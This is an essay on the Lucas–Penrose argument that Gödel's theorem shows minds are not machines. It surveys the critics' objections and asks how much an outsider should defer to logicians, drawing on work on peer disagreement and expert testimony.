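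By 1990 Lucas had stopped keeping up with the criticism, and he admitted that he often missed articles and might have overlooked a decisive objection. He inferred from the hostile replies that he must have "touched a raw nerve", but added that this did not prove him right.

Lucas has a better complaint about critics, Benacerraf among them, who turn his method for answering one mechanist at a time into a single formal proof and then find the proof faulty. Avron, by contrast, thinks that people who disagree about whether an argument is sound should first formalise it completely, because that brings out the hidden assumptions. Lucas may reasonably say that a formal version is not what he meant, but he then needs to give his critics another way to check the general conclusion.

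Penrose's explanation is that critics presume the argument must contain a flaw. He thought that some people held computationalism with "almost religious fervour", and was puzzled that so few took seriously the possibility that he was right. Such a presumption can be reasonable. An engineer assumes that a design for a perpetual-motion machine contains a mistake, because the conservation of energy is so well supported. Mechanism has nothing like that support, so Penrose could fairly complain about anyone who rejected his argument only because they presumed it was flawed.

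A presumption of mechanism explains why critics look for a flaw in the argument, but not whether the flaw exists. Chalmers and McCullough found that being certain of one's own soundness leads to a contradiction, whether or not mechanism is true. Feferman, another critic, doubted mechanism himself, so he had no reason to hope that Penrose was wrong.

### What are the critics supposed to miss?

Critics such as Boolos and Feferman could write down a system's Gödel sentence and prove that it is true if the system is consistent. Lucas accepted that machines can do this too. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar used a computer to check a proof of the first incompleteness theorem, and in 2013 Lawrence Paulson did the same for both theorems. The ability to follow Gödel's reasoning therefore does not distinguish people from machines, or some people from others.

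Critics and defenders disagree about whether we can know that the system is consistent, and accepting Lucas's argument doesn't show a special ability to know this. A very short program could take the description of any system F and print "G(F) is true, and I can see that it is". Its output would match Lucas's conclusion every time, but given PA + Euler it would print a falsehood.

The critics' caution does not suggest that they are machines either. Like the machine tutor and the human professor, any careful reasoner without a proof that a system is consistent should say only that its Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent.

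In a 1996 talk, Lucas suggested that the critics miss a more general point, that the method will always work. The series that begins with PA and PA₁ continues past its first infinite stretch, and logicians number the later stages with the ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene showed that no program can produce names for all the ordinals this process might use. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, concluded that people might also run out of names.

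Lucas fairly replied that Hofstadter was assuming that the mind has the machine's limits, which is the point in dispute. But Lucas himself holds that when the existing names run out, people will invent new ones by ingenuity and not by rule, and he says only that we can be confident of this. His critics think he is over-confident about what people will be able to do in the future, and someone who doubts that prediction is not overlooking an evident truth.

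Using this charge to defend the argument is circular, because only the argument's conclusion gives us a reason to think that its supporters have an ability that machines lack. The charge also conflicts with the argument. Lucas meant his reasoning to apply to any reasonably numerate person who can follow Gödel's theorem, whether or not that person agrees with him. Feferman, Boolos and Putnam easily meet this condition, so if they are machines, they are counterexamples to his conclusion.

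### Do mathematicians converge?

Penrose's 1989 argument depends on his claim that a correct argument that convinces one mathematician will convince any other who fully understands it. If some mathematicians were machines and others were not, some arguments could convince one group but never the other, and the profession would have no single system F for Gödel's theorem to apply to.

Avron turns this claim against Penrose. Almost every logician who has written about the argument rejects it, so if Penrose is right about how mathematicians come to agree, either the argument contains an error or all these logicians have failed to grasp it. Avron concludes that the argument contains an error, and adds sarcastically that Lucas and Penrose seem to believe that logicians they otherwise admire, including Gödel, suddenly become "extremely stupid" when they consider it.

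Penrose said that his critics had missed the point. Whether this is plausible depends on what it means to fully grasp an argument. If people grasp an argument only when it convinces them, then Penrose's claim is true by definition, and the agreement of mathematicians is no evidence of anything. If grasping an argument means being able to set out its steps and say which assumption each step uses, then Koellner, Stern and several others have grasped the argument and still reject it.

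Avron's inference is a good reply to Penrose but gives other people less reason to reject the argument, because Avron thinks the claim about convergence is false. Constructivists, for example, accept that something exists only when there is a way to construct it, and they reject some uses of the law that every statement is either true or false. Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue objected strongly to the axiom of choice, a principle about infinite collections of sets, without noticing that their own work relied on it.

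Penrose admitted in his footnote that assumptions about infinite sets can sometimes settle questions in arithmetic. Avron thinks this admission destroys Penrose's case, and gives an example. Let I be an axiom asserting that some enormous infinite set exists. Suppose Penrose doubts I and another mathematician, W, feels certain it is true. Then W also believes that ZFC + I is consistent, which is a P-sentence. If W really knows that I is true, he knows a P-sentence that Penrose seems to have no way of knowing, so by Penrose's own reasoning W's mind surpasses Penrose's.

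Penrose later allowed that there might be more than one ideal notion of proof, provided they never contradict each other about P-sentences. W and Penrose might then both be reliable, although W knows more. Nobody would conclude that Penrose is a machine, because the natural explanation is that W trusts an axiom that Penrose does not. The same explanation could apply when Penrose trusts ZF and Boolos hesitates.

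### Whiteley's sentence

Whiteley's objection to Lucas rests on this sentence:

*Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.*

Suppose Lucas could consistently assert Whiteley's sentence, which says that he cannot. The sentence would then be false. Once Lucas worked this out, he would have to deny what he had asserted, and so contradict himself. He therefore cannot consistently assert the sentence, which means that it is true. Whiteley and everyone else except Lucas can assert it consistently.

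Hofstadter went further and claimed that we would not even believe such a sentence. Martin and Engelman (1990), in *The Mind's I Has Two Eyes*, defended Lucas on the ground that he can recognise the sentence as true without asserting it. But a machine can similarly prove that its Gödel sentence is true if the machine is consistent, without asserting the sentence itself. Martin and Engelman's sympathetic restatement of Lucas's argument also begins with "the consistent formal system, L, that represents me", and so assumes the premise that most critics dispute.

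The difficulty does not depend on Lucas being a machine. Anyone's name can replace his, and everyone except that person can consistently assert the resulting truth. The same would hold for a being with non-computational powers. When Moravec and McCullough wrote similar sentences about Penrose, he called it a "travesty" to present his argument in this way. He objected that he was concerned with what mathematicians in general can understand, and that such sentences resemble "This sentence is false".

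Penrose was right that Whiteley's sentence differs from a Gödel sentence. A Gödel sentence is about whole numbers and is true or false whoever asserts it, while Whiteley's is about a person and what he can assert. Whiteley's sentence therefore does not refute Lucas's argument, but it does undermine the charge against the critics. If being unable to assert a truth that other people can assert were a sign of being a machine, Whiteley's sentence would show that Lucas was a machine and Whiteley was not.

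Machines may not be the only reasoners that cannot vouch for their own consistency. Schwarz derives this limit for a believer whose mathematical beliefs a machine could list, and notes that this assumption can be weakened. So a critic who declines to declare her own reasoning consistent may be avoiding a contradiction that other kinds of reasoner would also face.

### What would count as evidence?

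If the charge is true, people who accept the argument can do something that its critics cannot. Researchers could test this with P-sentences that nobody has yet settled. For each sentence X, they would ask supporters and critics whether PA + X is consistent, without letting them use a proof or a computer. Once mathematicians had settled enough of the sentences, the researchers would compare the scores. If supporters did far better than both critics and the best computer programs, that would be evidence of an unusual ability. It would not be conclusive, because for any finite list of correct answers, there is a program that produces it.

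Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with thousands of formulas, mostly without proofs, and later mathematicians showed that the great majority were correct. He also made confident mistakes about prime numbers. His success shows remarkable intuition, but not whether that intuition was computational.

Lucas would not expect supporters to do well in this test, since he claims only that people can sometimes tell whether a system is consistent.

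Evidence could also come from physics. Penrose accepts that nobody can directly observe whether the physical world behaves non-computably. Physicists would have to find a non-computable theory and confirm its other predictions, just as they came to regard planetary motion as deterministic because Newton's deterministic theory predicted it well. To support the charge, biologists would then have to show that some human brains use the new physics and that the critics' brains do not. Penrose's own theory gives no reason to expect this, because it places the relevant processes in microtubules, protein tubes found in everybody's nerve cells.

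This explanation also has difficulty with people who change their minds. Emil Post wrote down the inference and later rejected it, and it is hard to believe that his mind stopped being non-computational when he did. If his mind was of the same kind before and after, then accepting or rejecting the argument does not reveal what kind of mind a person has.

### If only some minds were non-computational

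If Lucas and Penrose had non-computational minds while their critics did not, mechanism would be false as a claim about all human beings. But Lucas's own conclusion that no mind is a machine would also be false, and so would Penrose's view that mathematicians share one kind of understanding.

Coder's objection would then be stronger than he intended, since most logicians would no longer count as non-machines. Lucas could not simply repeat his answer that everyone is a non-machine and that this is only more obvious in some cases. That answer depends on all human minds being of the same kind, which seems likely but does not follow from Gödel's theorem.

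Avron raises the same question about a single life, asking whether claims about "the mind of Gödel" concern Gödel at four or at seventy, and argues that a person's mind changes continually through learning and forgetting. If following Gödel's reasoning made a mind non-computational, people would become non-computational when they took a logic course and might become computational again when they forgot it.

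Ordinary mathematics would look much the same in such a mixed population. The computational mathematicians could still check every formal proof, and would differ from the others only about which axioms to trust. The non-computational minority could see that some axioms were true but could not prove it to anyone else. To the majority, both they and people who were certain but wrong would look like W, a mathematician who feels certain of an axiom that others doubt.

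## How much should an outsider defer to the experts?

Someone who feels certain of a claim that competent colleagues reject cannot tell from the feeling alone whether she has seen something they missed or made a mistake. Penrose was in this position once the commentaries on his first book came in, and so is any reader who finds his argument convincing and then learns that most logicians reject it. Since about 2005 philosophers have written a great deal about what such people should believe, concentrating on disputes between "epistemic peers", who have the same evidence and are about equally good at judging it. Readers who cannot check the logic have a different problem, because they must decide which of the disputants to trust.

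### Should Penrose have moved towards his critics?

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends dividing a restaurant bill. One calculates in her head that each person owes $43. Another, whose record at such sums is just as good, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should now regard the two answers as about equally likely. The first friend cannot dismiss the second's answer on the ground that the right one is $43, because that is the point in dispute. She needs an independent reason to think he made the mistake, for example that he has drunk more wine. Philosophers call this view conciliationism. Christensen adds that if seventeen expert calculators agreed on a different answer from the first friend's, it would be irrational for her to stay as sure as before, even if her answer was correct.

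Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for the same view. Two friends judge the winners of a long series of close horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them may reasonably be 70% confident that he is right. After a hundred disagreements, he would expect to have been right about seventy times and would conclude that he is much the better judge. But the disagreements alone are no evidence about who judges better. Elga infers that when a person disagrees with someone, his confidence in his own answer should equal the probability he would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in such a disagreement.

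Suppose someone had asked Penrose in 1988 whether he or Feferman was more likely to be right if they disagreed about the consequences of Gödel's theorem. Penrose had learned the theorem in a lecture course and had worked mainly on geometry and relativity. Feferman had spent his career on the subject and was editing Gödel's collected works. The sensible answer was Feferman, so by Elga's rule Penrose should have moved more than halfway towards Feferman's view, and further still when Boolos, Davis and Putnam also objected.

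Elga's defence of conciliationism offers Penrose a partial way to avoid deferring to the experts. Critics had complained that the view would force people to suspend judgement on nearly every controversial question. Elga replies with the example of Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have argued about related questions, such as whether humans have souls, and Ann thinks Beth got most of them wrong. Ann therefore never regarded Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion, and need not give Beth's opinion equal weight.

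Penrose could discount McDermott's verdict because he thinks McDermott is wrong about understanding and about what computers can do. A convinced mechanist could discount Penrose's on the same grounds. But Penrose couldn't dismiss Feferman this way, since Feferman shared his low opinion of computational models of the mind. If each camp discounts the other, the most informative verdicts come from people whose general outlook would lead us to expect the opposite verdict.

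Christensen grants that a diner may ignore a friend who says each person owes $450 when the whole bill is less than that. The diner knows that no share can exceed the total, a very reliable check that the friend has evidently not made. Penrose has no comparable check. Most of his critics accept that PA is consistent, which he might think it absurd to doubt, but they doubt that he could establish the consistency of whatever system matches the human mind.

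### What if the minority is right?

Conciliationism can seem unfair to someone who got the answer right. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that splitting the difference considers only what people believe and ignores the evidence they based their beliefs on. He imagines a mathematician who finds a genuine proof of a long-standing conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one by one, and each of them independently declares it unsound. Kelly agrees that she should become less confident, since she knows she sometimes makes mistakes. But the proof is about as strong as evidence gets, and it still counts. How much she should lower her confidence depends on how strong the original evidence is and how many people independently reject it. Kelly allows that if enough of them do, their opinions outweigh almost everything else.

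This is the best case for Penrose standing firm, but it helps him only if his argument is sound. If it isn't, both the original evidence and the experts' opinions count against him. A reader who has followed the parallel "proof" that Paris is not in France would still have a reason to reject Penrose's second argument even if every logician came to accept it. Someone who has not followed that proof cannot tell whether Penrose resembles Kelly's mathematician, so Kelly's view gives such a reader little help beyond a reason not to treat a count of expert opinions as all the evidence.

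The philosopher Peter van Inwagen made a bolder suggestion. He held opinions that people he considered at least his equals rejected, including David Lewis, who also rejected Lucas's argument. Van Inwagen was inclined to think he must have "some sort of incommunicable insight" that the others lacked. But he recognized that it would be a lucky coincidence if he were the one with the insight in all his disputes.

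Lucas and Penrose could claim such an insight, because they say that people can *see* the truth of a Gödel sentence. Christensen's example of two savants tests this kind of claim. Each can look at an eight-digit number and "see" whether it is prime, and each is almost always right. If they disagree about a number, Christensen argues, both should lose confidence, even though each still finds the answer obvious, because it was their record of correct answers that justified their trust. Nobody has a comparable record of seeing, without proof, whether arbitrary formal systems are consistent, and Frege and the four logicians on Davis's list all proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent.

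Penrose has another reason not to appeal to an insight he cannot convey, because his 1989 argument assumes that mathematicians can convey their insights to one another.

### Choosing between experts without knowing the subject

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) discusses how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert herself. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, their credentials, their interests and biases, their past records, and how many other experts agree with them.

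A novice usually cannot judge the steps of an expert's argument. Goldman calls such statements esoteric, and those a novice can check for herself exoteric. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. This test does not clearly favour the critics of Lucas and Penrose. Lucas replied at length to Putnam, Benacerraf and Lewis, and Penrose replied to his commentators point by point. Goldman also warns that a smooth performance can mislead, and Penrose's vivid books reached far more people than the technical papers against them.

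Outsiders can now check some of the relevant evidence for themselves, however. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ and 144⁵ both equal 61,917,364,224, so Euler's conjecture is false. Lucas's mechanist might have added that conjecture to PA in 1961, and the resulting system would have been inconsistent. This doesn't refute Lucas, but it shows why critics ask how he knows that a system is consistent.

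Goldman treats credentials such as degrees and appointments as a form of agreement, in which other experts vouch for someone's competence. Penrose shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for showing that general relativity leads to black holes. The prize is excellent evidence of his mathematical ability and his expertise in physics, but weaker evidence of expertise in logic. Elga similarly says that one may regard an adviser as an equal in arithmetic but not in ethics. Feferman has better credentials than Penrose on the interpretation of Gödel's theorems.

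Goldman warns that interests can bias experts. He cites a study of economic analyses of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Nobody pays logicians for a verdict on Lucas, but people on both sides have something at stake. Lucas used the argument to defend free will, Penrose built a theory of consciousness on it, and a researcher who hopes to build a thinking machine would rather it failed. Goldman thinks that a bias shared by a whole discipline is the hardest for an outsider to detect. Logicians could have one, but the survey evidence gives no sign that they are unusually sympathetic to the idea of thinking machines.

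Goldman considers an expert's track record perhaps the novice's best evidence. Few people can work out when the next eclipse will darken their town, but everyone there can see whether the astronomer was right. Disputes about Gödel's theorem rarely produce predictions that outsiders can check in this way. Penrose did make such predictions about computers, and his expectation that a few searching questions would expose a machine without understanding has fared badly. His opponents in AI have also made bad predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both failures concern judgements about minds and machines, so they don't affect how far to trust a logician on what follows from a theorem.

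### What are ten rejections worth?

Goldman's remaining test, agreement, seems to favour the critics overwhelmingly. He warns, however, that numbers mean little if the people who agree are not independent. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, the thousand opinions are worth no more than his. Suppose that X and Y both reject an argument. Their combined evidence is the product of two ratios:

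- how much likelier X is to reject the argument if it fails than if it works
- how much likelier Y is to reject it if it fails than if it works, *given that X has rejected it*

If Y copies X, Y rejects the argument whenever X does, whether or not the argument is sound, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's rejection adds no evidence. Goldman points out that this can be true even if Y doesn't always copy X. Someone who follows X only 40% of the time, but does so just as often when X is wrong as when X is right, also adds no evidence.

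The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that a competent judge is three times likelier to reject the Lucas–Penrose argument if it fails than if it works. A reader who starts with even odds and learns of one rejection should then put the chance that it fails at 75%. Ten fully independent rejections multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, which is 59,049. Ten copies of one opinion multiply them by 3. Between these extremes, the first rejection counts for 3 and each later one for something less:

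| Factor for each later rejection | Combined factor for ten | Chance that the argument fails, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies) | 3 | 75% |
| 1.2 | about 15 | 94% |
| 1.5 | about 115 | 99% |
| 3 (independent) | 59,049 | 99.998% |

The critics of Lucas and Penrose are not fully independent. Putnam and Benacerraf were colleagues at Princeton and edited an anthology together, and Boolos wrote his doctorate under Putnam. By the time Boolos, Chalmers and Rucker made the objection about consistency, it had been in print for decades. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen on how strong such influences can be. Cohen noticed that almost all the philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford believed in an important distinction between analytic truths, which hold by virtue of meaning, and synthetic ones. Most of those who trained at Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction,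 rejected it, and Cohen could not believe that the difference was an accident.

Other features of the literature suggest that the critics reached their views independently. Feferman trained at Berkeley under Alfred Tarski, Krajewski works in Warsaw and Avron in Tel Aviv, and no single school connects them. The critics also give different diagnoses, which followers of a guru would not do. Benacerraf did not simply repeat Putnam's objection, and Chalmers and McCullough found a difficulty that neither Putnam nor Benacerraf had raised. A critic who starts from someone else's objection can still add evidence if she agrees only after looking for answers to it and finding that they fail. Lucas's published replies gave later critics plenty of answers to examine.

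Different diagnoses do not guarantee independence, however, because people who are sure that the conclusion is false may each find a different excuse for rejecting the argument. Their rejections would then come from a shared belief in mechanism, just as the followers' opinions come from the guru. A factor between 1.2 and 1.5 for each later rejection seems reasonable. Ten rejections would then count for far more than a single rejection, but their combined factor would be far less than 59,049.

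Selective publication also weakens the evidence. The factor of 3 would hold if, for example, 75% of competent judges reject the argument when it fails and 25% reject it when it works. Suppose that one in ten of those who reject it publish, but only one in a hundred of those who accept it. Then about 97% of published verdicts will be rejections if the argument fails, and about 77% if it works. So a published rejection raises the odds that the argument fails by a factor of only about 1.26, and ten independent ones raise them by a factor of about 10.

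On the same assumptions, a published defence would be evidence for the argument by a factor of about seven. The scarcity of defences by logicians is therefore more informative than another refutation would be.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who put the odds at ten to one in favour of the argument before hearing of any critics, and who then applies a factor of 15 against it, should be only about 60% confident that it fails. She should consider the reasons for the rejections as well as their number, and some of those reasons are short enough for a patient reader to check.

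### Which experts, on which question?

Whether the Lucas–Penrose argument works depends on several questions, which belong to different specialists. Logicians are the experts on what Gödel's theorem says and on whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. Agreement is easier to reach on these questions because a disputed step can be written out and checked. Terence Tao found the mistake in Nelson's proof within days, and Penrose accepted Feferman's correction about omega-consistency. Christensen remarks that in large parts of mathematics, equally competent people seldom disagree, but that they often disagree about philosophy, where he thinks even the best practitioners make mistakes fairly often.

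The argument also has premises about people. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and physicists are as qualified as logicians to judge whether there is a definite set of sentences that human beings could prove, and whether brains obey computable laws. Penrose knows more physics than nearly all his critics. The premise that attracts most objections, that we could know the system matching our minds to be sound, involves both logic and philosophy. Logicians know how consistency proofs work and how often confident people have been wrong, and philosophers study what counts as knowing.

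Research on philosophical expertise gives reasons to be cautious about deferring to the philosophers. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. He had argued earlier that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements. His arguments apply to opinions about whether a brain could be a computer, which nobody can yet check, but much less to proofs, where experts plainly outperform novices.

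The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested one such bias. In a 2012 study, they gave moral puzzles in varying order to philosophers, other academics and non-academics. One puzzle involved pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, and another involved flipping a switch to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. People who consider the push first tend to judge the switch more harshly. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the other two groups, and it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, neither time to reflect nor specialist knowledge of the puzzles reduced the effect.

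Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied reactions to imaginary cases, so their finding applies best to the parts of this debate that depend on similar reactions, such as "We can surely see that this system is consistent" and "a mere program could never understand". Both sides rely on such judgements, so the finding does not favour either. It applies poorly to Feferman's counterexample or Krajewski's theorem, because a reader who checks these arguments step by step will reach the same conclusion whatever order she reads them in.

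A study by the philosophers Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt is closer to the present case because it asked philosophers to rate arguments, in this case well-known ones for and against the existence of God. Theists tended to find the arguments for God's existence stronger, and atheists the arguments against it. Mechanists and anti-mechanists would probably differ in the same way over Lucas and Penrose. The correlation does not show that belief distorted the ratings, since some people may have become theists or atheists because of the arguments. But it is a good reason to give a mechanist's verdict, when stated without supporting reasons, less weight than Gödel's or Feferman's.

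An outsider should therefore defer heavily to logicians on what Gödel's theorem establishes and much less to anyone on what minds are like. She can judge the argument without settling what minds are like, because the argument fails if any part of it fails. If she is 95% confident that the logicians are right that we can't learn from Gödel's theorem whether the system matching our minds is consistent, she can give the argument at most a 5% chance of working, whatever she believes about the mind.
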